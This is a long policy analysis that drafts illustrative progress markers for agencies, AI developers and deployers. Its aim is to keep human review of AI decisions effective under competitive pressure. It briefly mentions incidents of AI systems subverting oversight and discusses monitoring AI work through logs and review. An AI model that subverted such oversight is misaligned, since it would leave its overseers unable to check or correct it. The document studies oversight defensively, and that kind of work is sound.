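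The right to suspend a model would help an agency get out of a bad arrangement. But suspension stops the system's work on every claim, so an agency with a backlog will hesitate to use it. Suspension also doesn't help a caseworker who thinks one proposal is wrong, so agencies still need override rights.

GSA had to bargain for its clause. An early draft would have given the government a license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA had dropped this by June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted. GSA did strengthen its position on suspension. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the performance problem, and the final clause has no such limit. A single agency has less to bargain with than GSA, so agencies have good reason to act together.

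Other instructions to buyers concern the answers that AI systems give. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on a memo on how defense acquisition leaders should support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A system could satisfy both directives even if nobody had the power to refuse its proposals.

Rules are weak evidence of what buyers do. The best account of their behavior is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole government. The contracts predate OMB's memo, so they show the habits the memo has to change but not how many agencies now comply with it.

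Some agencies received AI they hadn't asked for. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor also offered a chatbot that met no stated requirement. Others gave up useful contract terms because they were short of time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted a system to help write plans for reducing disaster damage and used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses AI to assess benefit claims, is closest to the institute's subject. Its officials said that they lacked the technical experts to set good criteria for choosing a vendor and that their standard contract language for AI was out of date.

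Agencies do sometimes refuse an offer. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software over its price, which was around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. GAO describes no agency that refused a contract because its staff couldn't overrule the system, though GAO wasn't looking for such cases.

The four agencies also had no policy requiring staff to record lessons from AI purchases. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs abandoned a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Nobody documented the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. Officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome contract terms that other agencies had vetted. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons.

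### Twelve markers for the buying agencies

With this baseline, the institute could write the set below, which is invented for illustration. An override log records every case in which a reviewer refused or changed the system's proposal. Exit rights let an agency end a contract and take its data to another vendor.

| Grade | Marker | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. Procurement officers go through a current AI contract with the institute and mark the terms that stop staff from overruling the system. | The marked contract |
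| Expect to see | 2. The agency's tender states which decisions the system makes and which a named official makes. | The tender |
| Expect to see | 3. Procurement officers ask every bidder, in writing, to show how a reviewer would refuse or reverse a proposal. | The questions and the bidders' replies |
| Like to see | 4. Caseworkers try the shortlisted systems on the agency's own past cases and report whether they can see enough to disagree. | The caseworkers' reports |
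| Like to see | 5. The head of the service limits the number of cases per reviewer before the system goes live, and assigns enough staff to keep to the limit. | Staffing plans and actual caseloads |
| Like to see | 6. The agency turns down or renegotiates a contract that lacks override logs or exit rights. | Letters to the vendor and successive drafts |
| Like to see | 7. Contract managers read the override log every quarter, with a sample of cases in which reviewers agreed with the system, and act on what they find. | Meeting notes and the changes that followed |
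| Like to see | 8. The agency keeps each new AI feature switched off until the head of the service has decided who reviews its output. | The dates of the decision and of first use |
| Love to see | 9. Agencies write one override clause together and turn away vendors who reject it. | Contracts, and the vendors' own accounts |
| Love to see | 10. Agencies publish which contracts they refused, and why. | The published list |
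| Love to see | 11. The agency chooses a system that its staff can overrule over a cheaper one that they can't. | The record of how the agency compared bids |
| Love to see | 12. The agency suspends a system when its own checks show that reviewers can no longer refuse proposals in practice. | The suspension notice, and how staff handled cases afterwards |

Markers 2 and 3 extend OMB's rule on tenders, under which vendors learn that a use is high-impact but not necessarily who will make the decision. Marker 8 addresses cases like the maintenance chatbot, where a vendor supplies AI that nobody planned for.

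Marker 7 includes the sample because an empty override log is ambiguous. The system may be making very few mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped looking for them. A manager can tell which only by reading some of the cases that reviewers approved.

The hard part of marker 9 is turning vendors away. Officials already say they want shared terms, so agencies might easily adopt a common clause and then waive it for the first vendor who objects. Marker 11 is the closest to competitive delegation, since the agency accepts a higher price to keep its staff's power to refuse. The Army's refusal doesn't count toward marker 11, because the Army was trying to avoid a high price.

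The institute also has to allow for how slowly governments buy things. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that some contracts take two years to award. In a 36-month program, many agencies might complete only one AI purchase, and some might complete none. Markers 2, 3, 4 and 11 depend on a new purchase, so an agency could miss all four without having resisted anything. Markers 1, 6, 7, 8 and 12 can appear under existing contracts. Renewals are a good time for marker 6, and US officers have an extra reason to reopen the terms then because OMB's memo applies to renewals.

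The set leaves out the use of AI to choose between bids because the institute has limited itself to decisions about claims. An officer who let an AI system rank the bidders would still be delegating a consequential decision. No federal acquisition rule governed this use of AI in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

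### Four faulty markers and how to repair them

People in a workshop will also propose markers that sound right but would be useless in practice. The four below have common faults.

| Fault | Faulty marker | Repaired marker |
|---|---|---|
| An end state in disguise | Claimants keep a real say in decisions about their benefits. | The agency gives every refused claimant the name of an official who can reverse the refusal. |
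| An attitude that nobody can observe | Procurement officers value human oversight. | Procurement officers question vendors about override rights without a prompt from the institute. |
| A document that nobody uses | The agency has a policy on AI oversight. | Heads of service cite the policy when they send a purchase back for changes. |
| An activity of the program itself | Procurement officers receive the institute's training. | Procurement officers adapt the institute's draft clause and use it in a live tender. |

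The first marker is faulty because claimants aren't the boundary partner and the marker doesn't describe anything an agency does. It's tempting because everyone in the workshop agrees with it. Earl and colleagues suggest asking, "What would you see if you visited the boundary partners?" A visitor to an agency could read the refusal letters and see whether they named anyone.

Attitudes matter, but a program has to look for them in what people do. Smutylo, whom Nyangaga and Schaeffer quote, held that a change of attitude that is significant to the program will show up in behavior. An officer may tell the institute that she values oversight just to be polite, but if she presses a vendor about it when nobody from the institute is there, she probably means it.

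Policies are harder to judge, because someone at the agency had to write one. In one of Nyangaga and Schaeffer's examples, the first marker for a group of senior managers was adopting a policy on sharing information within their organization. They point out that such a policy may be only a document, and that following it is a further change. The institute could keep the policy as an "expect to see" marker if another marker covered its use.

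The last fault is easy to miss when the partner is the subject of the sentence. "Officers receive training," for example, describes something the institute did. Even experienced users make this kind of mistake. Nyangaga and Schaeffer found that two of the seven markers in one set did not describe changes in the partner.

Adding all four repaired markers would bring the set to 16, one over the ceiling. Staff would then have to choose the ones that best show whether an agency is changing. They might drop marker 1, since an officer can mark up a contract and then do nothing about it.

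### Agreeing on the markers with the agencies

Earl and colleagues want partners to find the markers worthwhile too, and say that a program can negotiate them before, during or after the workshop. The institute can't bring 25 agencies together, but it could invite a few procurement officers, a head of service and a caseworker, and then send the draft to the other agencies.

Marker 10 would probably cause the most trouble. Agencies may fear that publishing a refusal will prompt the vendor to sue, or will reveal confidential terms. The institute might accept a version in which agencies share refusals only with one another. For US federal agencies, OMB's memo already provides for a closed online repository of contract clauses and other tools. Claimants and journalists would lose a source of information, but other buyers would still learn which terms to look out for.

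Negotiation can also make a set too easy, because an agency will readily agree to changes it was going to make anyway. Before showing anyone the draft, the institute should ask each agency what it already plans to change in the next year. It can then leave those changes out, or note that they were already planned.

Events outside the program can also make a marker too easy. Suppose the institute had agreed in early 2026 on the "love to see" marker "The agency's contract lets it suspend the system at any time." After October, a US agency could have met it by buying through a GSA contract with the new clause, even if nobody at the agency had asked for that right. Staff would need to replace the marker with one about using the right, such as marker 12.

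## Progress markers for AI developers, and how developers have behaved so far

Buying agencies can demand systems that their staff can overrule, but only developers can build them. Developers also delegate work to their own AI systems, which write code and help with research, and a developer that checks all of that work may fall behind one that doesn't. An outcome challenge for developers should therefore cover both what they sell and how they work. It should leave out other parts of AI safety, such as stopping a model from helping someone make a weapon, because a developer could do that well and still sell systems that nobody can supervise.

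The invented institute could write:

> The institute intends to see AI developers that know and publish how much of their own research and engineering they hand to AI systems. These developers employ enough people with the time and authority to refuse what those systems propose, and they sell systems whose actions a customer's staff can inspect, refuse and reverse. They keep to these practices even when a rival drops them, and they agree with rivals on limits that outsiders can verify.

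A government institute with access to executives could use the statement unchanged. The small institute, whose partners are a few employees, would instead record what those employees did toward the change, such as working out how much code goes unreviewed or objecting when a manager wants to drop a review step.

Someone writing a first draft of the progress markers might expect to see a developer publish how much of its code AI writes, like to see it promise to pause if it can't make its next system safe, and love to see it call for limits that would also bind its rivals. By July 2026, leading developers had done versions of all three. These actions did not show that developers would keep supervising their systems once supervision became expensive.

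### How much developers delegate

Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Human developers review the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems work with increasing autonomy.

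The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of delegation. One engineer might plan a change in detail, have an AI system write every line and read the result carefully. Another might take seconds to approve a change that an AI system both proposed and wrote. Google's figure would count both as AI-written code that a human had reviewed.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave a more useful number in October 2026. About 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans neither steered nor contributed to the other 12% or so, though someone may still have approved those changes.

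Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that humans remained involved even as some parts became automated. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. Both accounts could be true, since AI might do much of the work on each new model without making overall progress any faster. But outsiders can't tell from them whether the laboratory delegated more work to AI in November than in October. A progress marker on disclosure should therefore specify that developers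 report the same measure at regular intervals.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures that would also help. They track how far AI takes over AI research, and they include the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. Researchers' use of time comes closest to measuring effective review, because it could show whether the people who supervise AI systems have enough time to do so.

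Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but with AI agents, code review held back much of the gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

This is partly good news, because the reviewers were evidently still finding things to correct. It also gives managers a reason to cut review. A manager with a queue of finished code can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or let some code through unread, which is the cheapest option in the short run. The firms in the study used an engineering analytics platform and weren't necessarily AI developers, so the institute would have to ask its contacts which option their own managers chose.

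Developers may also delegate supervision to AI. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including misbehavior by AI systems. Such records would be excellent evidence of how much a developer delegates, but the institute would also want to know who reads what the AI flags and whether anyone checks what it doesn't flag.

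### The White House commitments and the safety frameworks

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had disclosed about keeping these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on each indicator, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

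The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct, so the average of 53% doesn't mean that the companies broke about half of their promises. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document, and the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its weights well but not publish how, since a description could help a thief. Some of the companies largely don't develop models and had little to guard. The scores could also overstate conduct, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that it carried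 out badly.

It also doesn't show that the promises changed anything, because a company that tested its models before 2023 could earn the points for testing without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

Much of the difficulty came from the wording. The companies had promised, for example, to empower their trust and safety teams, and the scorers had to decide what would count as doing so. Writing a progress marker requires the same decision, which is easier to make before a company makes a promise than afterwards. The commitments have little to do with competitive delegation. None of the 30 indicators covers how much of its own work a company hands to AI, or whether a customer's staff can overrule the AI they buy.

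After a summit in Seoul in 2024, many developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Researchers scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The low scores are partly what you would expect in a young field, but a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would have scored 54%.

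The frameworks' vagueness is a bigger problem for a program than their low scores. The researchers found it hard to predict from the frameworks what a company would decide, or to determine whether it had kept its commitments. An institute can't record that a developer kept a commitment if neither the institute nor the developer could say what would count as breaking it.

### Promises that companies weakened

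A promise to pause is different, because it is fairly clear what keeping it would involve and everyone knows it could be expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and no company scored above C+ overall. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

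The graders were not neutral about AI. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. The grades also depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. But anyone can check the finding about the pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies, and Anthropic has described its change openly.

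Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. A new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company aims to promote the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

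Anthropic says that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

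Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had been slow to act on safety, and some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic did say the old policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed it to develop better filters against weapons research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

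*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one less noticed change that bears directly on delegating research to AI. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that commitment and sets a single, higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. As a result, the company could now hand over much more of its research before its policy required anything special of it.

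People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about how bad the new policy is. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many believe the company broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any laboratory's promises. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to a more favorable view. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they prefer one that admits its limits to one that makes a promise it wouldn't keep. Their main reservation about the new reports is that Anthropic still largely grades its own work.

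They also point out that a footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. A reader who missed the footnote would have thought the promise much firmer than it was. Whether or not the company acted in good faith, an institute that recorded the 2023 promise as a lasting change in behavior would have been wrong.

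A weaker promise doesn't always mean worse conduct, though. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's footnote wasn't unusual. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025. They found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to judging a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released.

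OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for lowering its safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm that another developer's system had the same dangerous capability without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards would work for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models more loosely with tools that were already available. These clauses set out what the companies may do, and Williams and colleagues report no case of a company using one.

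The reasoning behind the clauses is sensible up to a point. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model may cost a lot and prevent little. Companies may also fear losing customers to a rival that skips the expense, although none gives this reason in its framework.

To rely on the argument, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Companies struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without knowing whether the model had passed the threshold for them. It would know far less about a rival's model, and it would have a commercial interest in finding that the argument holds.

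The third is harder still. The terrorist might not know about the rival's model, or might do more harm by using both models together. Other harms grow with the number of people exposed, so bad medical advice from two chatbots will reach more patients than from one. And if every company accepts a small increase in risk because its rivals did, the increases add up. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

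The argument is weaker for competitive delegation than for weapons. A terrorist may need only one model without safeguards, so a second might add little. But when a second developer removes the approval steps from its product, more customers start working without review, and a third developer has one fewer rival to cite as proof that customers still buy products with review. Each company can truthfully say that it only matched the market, even though their combined decisions changed it.

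Anthropic's worry about falling behind is a different argument and harder to dismiss, because it might be better for a careful developer with imperfect safeguards to stay in the lead than for a careless one to take it. But the same reasoning could justify almost any relaxation of safeguards, and nobody can check it, because it depends on what would have happened if the company had waited.

Joint limits would answer both arguments, since no company would fall behind. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none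 specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### Writing markers for behavior that lasts

A marker for developers must cover whether a behavior lasts under pressure, such as a rival's release, a slipping schedule or a system about to cross one of the company's own thresholds, as well as whether the company announced it. The ten markers below are invented for illustration, and the last column compares them with what developers had done by late 2026.

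| Grade | Marker | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. The developer publishes, twice a year and on the same definitions, how much of its code and research AI produces and how much a person still steers. | Google has given figures, but on different measures and at irregular intervals. |
| Expect to see | 2. Managers track how long people spend reviewing AI-written work and how often they reject it. | Not public. The institute would ask its contacts. |
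| Expect to see | 3. The developer names the people who can stop an AI system's work inside the company or hold up its release. | The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. |
| Like to see | 4. The developer sells each more autonomous system with controls that let a customer's staff refuse or reverse single actions. | The institute would have to try each product. |
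| Like to see | 5. When reviewers can't keep up with AI-written work, managers add reviewers or slow the system down. | Chen and Stratton found the bottleneck at other firms. The institute would ask how its contacts' managers respond. |
| Like to see | 6. The developer keeps a published limit on delegation after a rival releases a comparable system with less review. | Four companies weakened their pledges to pause, which are the closest comparison. |
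| Like to see | 7. Before relaxing a limit, the developer publishes its reasons and its evidence about what rivals are doing. | Anthropic published its reasons in February 2026, but they concerned a situation that it expected and had not yet seen. |
| Love to see | 8. The developer holds back a system that people can't yet supervise, although a rival already sells one. | Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was a related step, but it held back the training of a model and not a finished system. |
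| Love to see | 9. The developer lets an outside body inspect its records and publish whether it kept its limits. | Anthropic has promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of the results. |
| Love to see | 10. The developer accepts joint limits on delegation with its rivals, with a stated trigger and outside verification. | Developers have made conditional calls for a joint pause. |

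Marker 6 needs the most preparation. Before a limit is tested, the institute and its contacts should agree on what counts as a comparable system, because afterwards a company could always find a difference. They should also read the conditions attached to the limit, including those in footnotes. If a company may drop the limit whenever a rival does, the institute should record that limit as conditional from the start.

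The date of the check also matters. Suppose one of the two developers announces in month 4 that an engineer will approve every change an AI system makes to its training code. In month 15, a rival releases a stronger model and says that its agents work unattended. By month 17, the first developer's engineers are approving only a sample. An institute that checked in month 12 should have recorded the limit as "not yet tested" rather than "kept", because no rival had yet put pressure on it. The institute should also count a limit as dropped if the company withdraws it before a rival applies such pressure, since Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation.

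Policies can change quickly and with little publicity. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy in April and May 2026. The institute should save a dated copy of every limit it tracks and compare it with each new version.

Marker 7 gives a company some credit for openly revising a limit, because keeping a promise isn't always the best behavior. A limit may turn out to be badly designed, and a program that treated every revision as a failure would lead its contacts to write vague limits or hide their doubts. The marker sits below marker 8 because explaining a revision is much easier than holding a system back.

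For marker 4, the institute would have to look at how customers use the controls, which a developer may not know. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Amodei was pressed about Anthropic's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. But nobody could say whether that person's review was effective without knowing how much time and what information they had.

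Employees who work with the institute can act on most of the "expect to see" markers themselves. An engineer could calculate how many changes went through without a human steering them and propose that the company publish the figure. A product manager could specify an undo button. The later markers depend on executives, who will want to know what their rivals are doing, so one of the competitor clauses could be useful. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own at reducing the risks it prioritizes, and if it could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost. The promise concerns catastrophic risks, and Anthropic doesn't commit to delaying anything in the meantime. Still, if staff at one developer found a cheap way to keep people in charge of AI agents,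 the institute could help them publish what it cost and how well it worked, in enough detail for a competitor to copy it.

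## Progress markers for deployers and professional bodies

Deployers set reviewers' caseloads, and professional bodies set the duty to review. A doctor, lawyer or accountant who has the duty but not the time takes the blame for her employer's understaffing. If she has no duty to review, a manager can cut the time she is given for it in the next round of savings. The invented institute should therefore write the markers for these two types of partner together.

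For illustration, suppose that its three professional bodies represent doctors who assess disability claims, lawyers who handle appeals and accountants who audit insurers.

### A reviewer with 200 cases a day

Suppose one of the institute's 12 deployers is an insurer, and one of its reviewers checks 200 proposed decisions in an eight-hour day. That gives her 2.4 minutes per case if she takes no breaks. One day the insurer's quality team replaces 20 correct proposals with wrong ones, and arranges to remove them before any customer receives a letter. She catches six, so her detection rate is 30%.

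At least 10% of that day's proposals were wrong. The insurer's ordinary records would show that a person reviewed all 200 cases and, if she changed nothing else, that she overruled the system in 3% of them. A manager might conclude that the system was right 97% of the time. This is nominal review, in which a person approves every case but lacks the time, information or authority to refuse the bad ones.

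The test doesn't show which of the three she lacks. To find out, the quality team could give her 48 cases the next day, which allows ten minutes for each. If she then caught most of the planted errors, time was probably the problem. If she still caught only 30%, the team should look at what her screen shows and at what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the system.

One day's test is also imprecise. With six of 20 planted errors caught, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If the team planted 100 errors over several weeks and she caught 30, the range would narrow to about 21% to 40%. The team should also count the correct proposals she changes, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

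### How well people catch AI errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind, asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables. The last seven counted toward the results, and four of these came with a wrong figure.

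Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or category. But when spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure, they caught only 31%. An insurer that planted only typing errors would therefore get a misleadingly high detection rate. It should also plant errors of judgment, such as a claim refused because of a misread policy exclusion.

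Beck and colleagues also asked some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The extra work led them to miss more errors but also to raise fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey about AI, those who liked it more missed more errors than the skeptics did.

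Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other differences. Participants set their own pace, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a manager cuts the time available. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which time limits made people rely more on an AI's initial suggestion.

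Online workers have little at stake, and trained staff may do better. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, and those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. But a real system may be wrong much less often than the one in the experiment, and rare errors are probably harder to notice.

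Expertise does not fully protect reviewers either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also recounts how judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier habits. Reviewers' habits can change after a system is introduced, so a deployer should repeat its tests.

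Deployers can design review screens to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research finding that some designs do this by making people think before they accept an AI's answer, but that people rate these designs less favorably than easier ones. A deployer that picks the screen its staff like most might therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

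### New York City's hiring law

Experiments that test what reviewers can do don't show how their employers behave. Some of the best evidence on employers comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has regulated hiring software since July 2023. Hiring is outside the institute's subject, but these employers are deployers, and the law requires them to disclose how they use automated tools.

Every year, an employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor compare how its software treats applicants of different sexes and races. It must also publish a summary and notify applicants that it uses the software.

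*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't say that the rest had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how they describe the role of their staff.

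An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters weigh the software's score against other factors, even if the recruiters accept nearly every score. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many employers did this and how many didn't use such software at all.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI. Even full compliance would reveal little about human review, because the audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. The results would look the same whether or not a recruiter ever disagreed with the software.

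The city's own checks were poor. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department received very few complaints, but this is poor evidence that employers were complying, since many complaints may never have reached it.

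The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a larger budget and staff, and its commissioner had made algorithmic decision-making an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Employers may take the law more seriously in response.

Connecticut has chosen a weaker approach. From October 2027, employers there will have to notify people when software is a substantial factor in an employment decision, but they won't need a bias audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required employers to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, according to Washington Legal Foundation. A rejected applicant will know that software was involved, but not whether anyone had time to check what it proposed.

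The institute should expect similar problems with its own evidence. Two of its staff should score the same records separately, since when two public bodies reviewed the same documents, one found one problem and the other found 17. When a deployer shows them nothing, staff should record "not known" instead of assuming that the deployer has done nothing.

### Markers for deployers

The institute could write this outcome challenge:

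The institute intends to see deployers work out how many cases a person can properly check before they decide how many reviewers to employ. These deployers would show reviewers the evidence behind each proposal and let them refuse it without penalty. They would also test whether reviewers catch errors and act on the results. When an AI system causes harm, they would return the decision to people, even if their competitors leave such decisions to AI.

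The eight markers below are invented for illustration.

| Grade | Marker | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. Operations managers record how often reviewers change or refuse the AI's proposals. | The monthly figures for each team |
| Expect to see | 2. Managers record how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, and name the person who sets that number. | Rosters and system logs |
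| Like to see | 3. Managers staff review so that each case gets a set minimum of time, and let cases wait when reviewers are short. | Time per case, and the queue on a busy day |
| Like to see | 4. The deployer makes refusing a proposal no more work than accepting it. | The review screen in use |
| Like to see | 5. Quality staff plant errors of several kinds and report the detection rate to the executive in charge. | The test records |
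| Like to see | 6. After a poor result, managers cut caseloads or give reviewers better information, and then test again. | Changes to rosters or screens, and the next result |
| Love to see | 7. After evidence of harm, executives take a decision back from the AI and have people make it. | The date of the change, and who decided the cases afterwards |
| Love to see | 8. Executives keep the minimum review time after a competitor cuts its own. | Rosters from before and after the competitor's change |

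Marker 1 wouldn't expose the reviewer with 200 cases, because it would produce only the 3% figure. Marker 2 would raise suspicion, because 2.4 minutes is very little time to read a disputed claim, though it might be enough for a claim about a lost suitcase. Marker 5 would expose her, because only a test with known errors shows how many she misses.

Marker 3 would probably have prevented the problem. With a minimum of ten minutes per case, one reviewer could check 48 cases a day, and the insurer would need just over four reviewers for its 200 cases. The insurer would have to pay them, which is why marker 8 comes so late in the set.

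Managers could meet marker 3 on paper in several ways. If the minimum is an average, a reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each of 100 cases and 4.3 minutes on each of the others and still average 2.4 minutes. The institute should therefore look at the shortest reviews as well as the average. A reviewer might also leave a case open on her screen while she does something else, so meeting the minimum should count for little if the detection rate stays low.

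A manager could also send fewer cases for review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between people "in the loop", who approve each decision, people "on the loop", who step in for exceptions, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and look at overall performance. If the insurer sent its reviewer 48 cases and let the other 152 through, she would have ten minutes for each, but no one would review most customers' cases. The institute should ask what share of cases go unreviewed and how the insurer chooses them.

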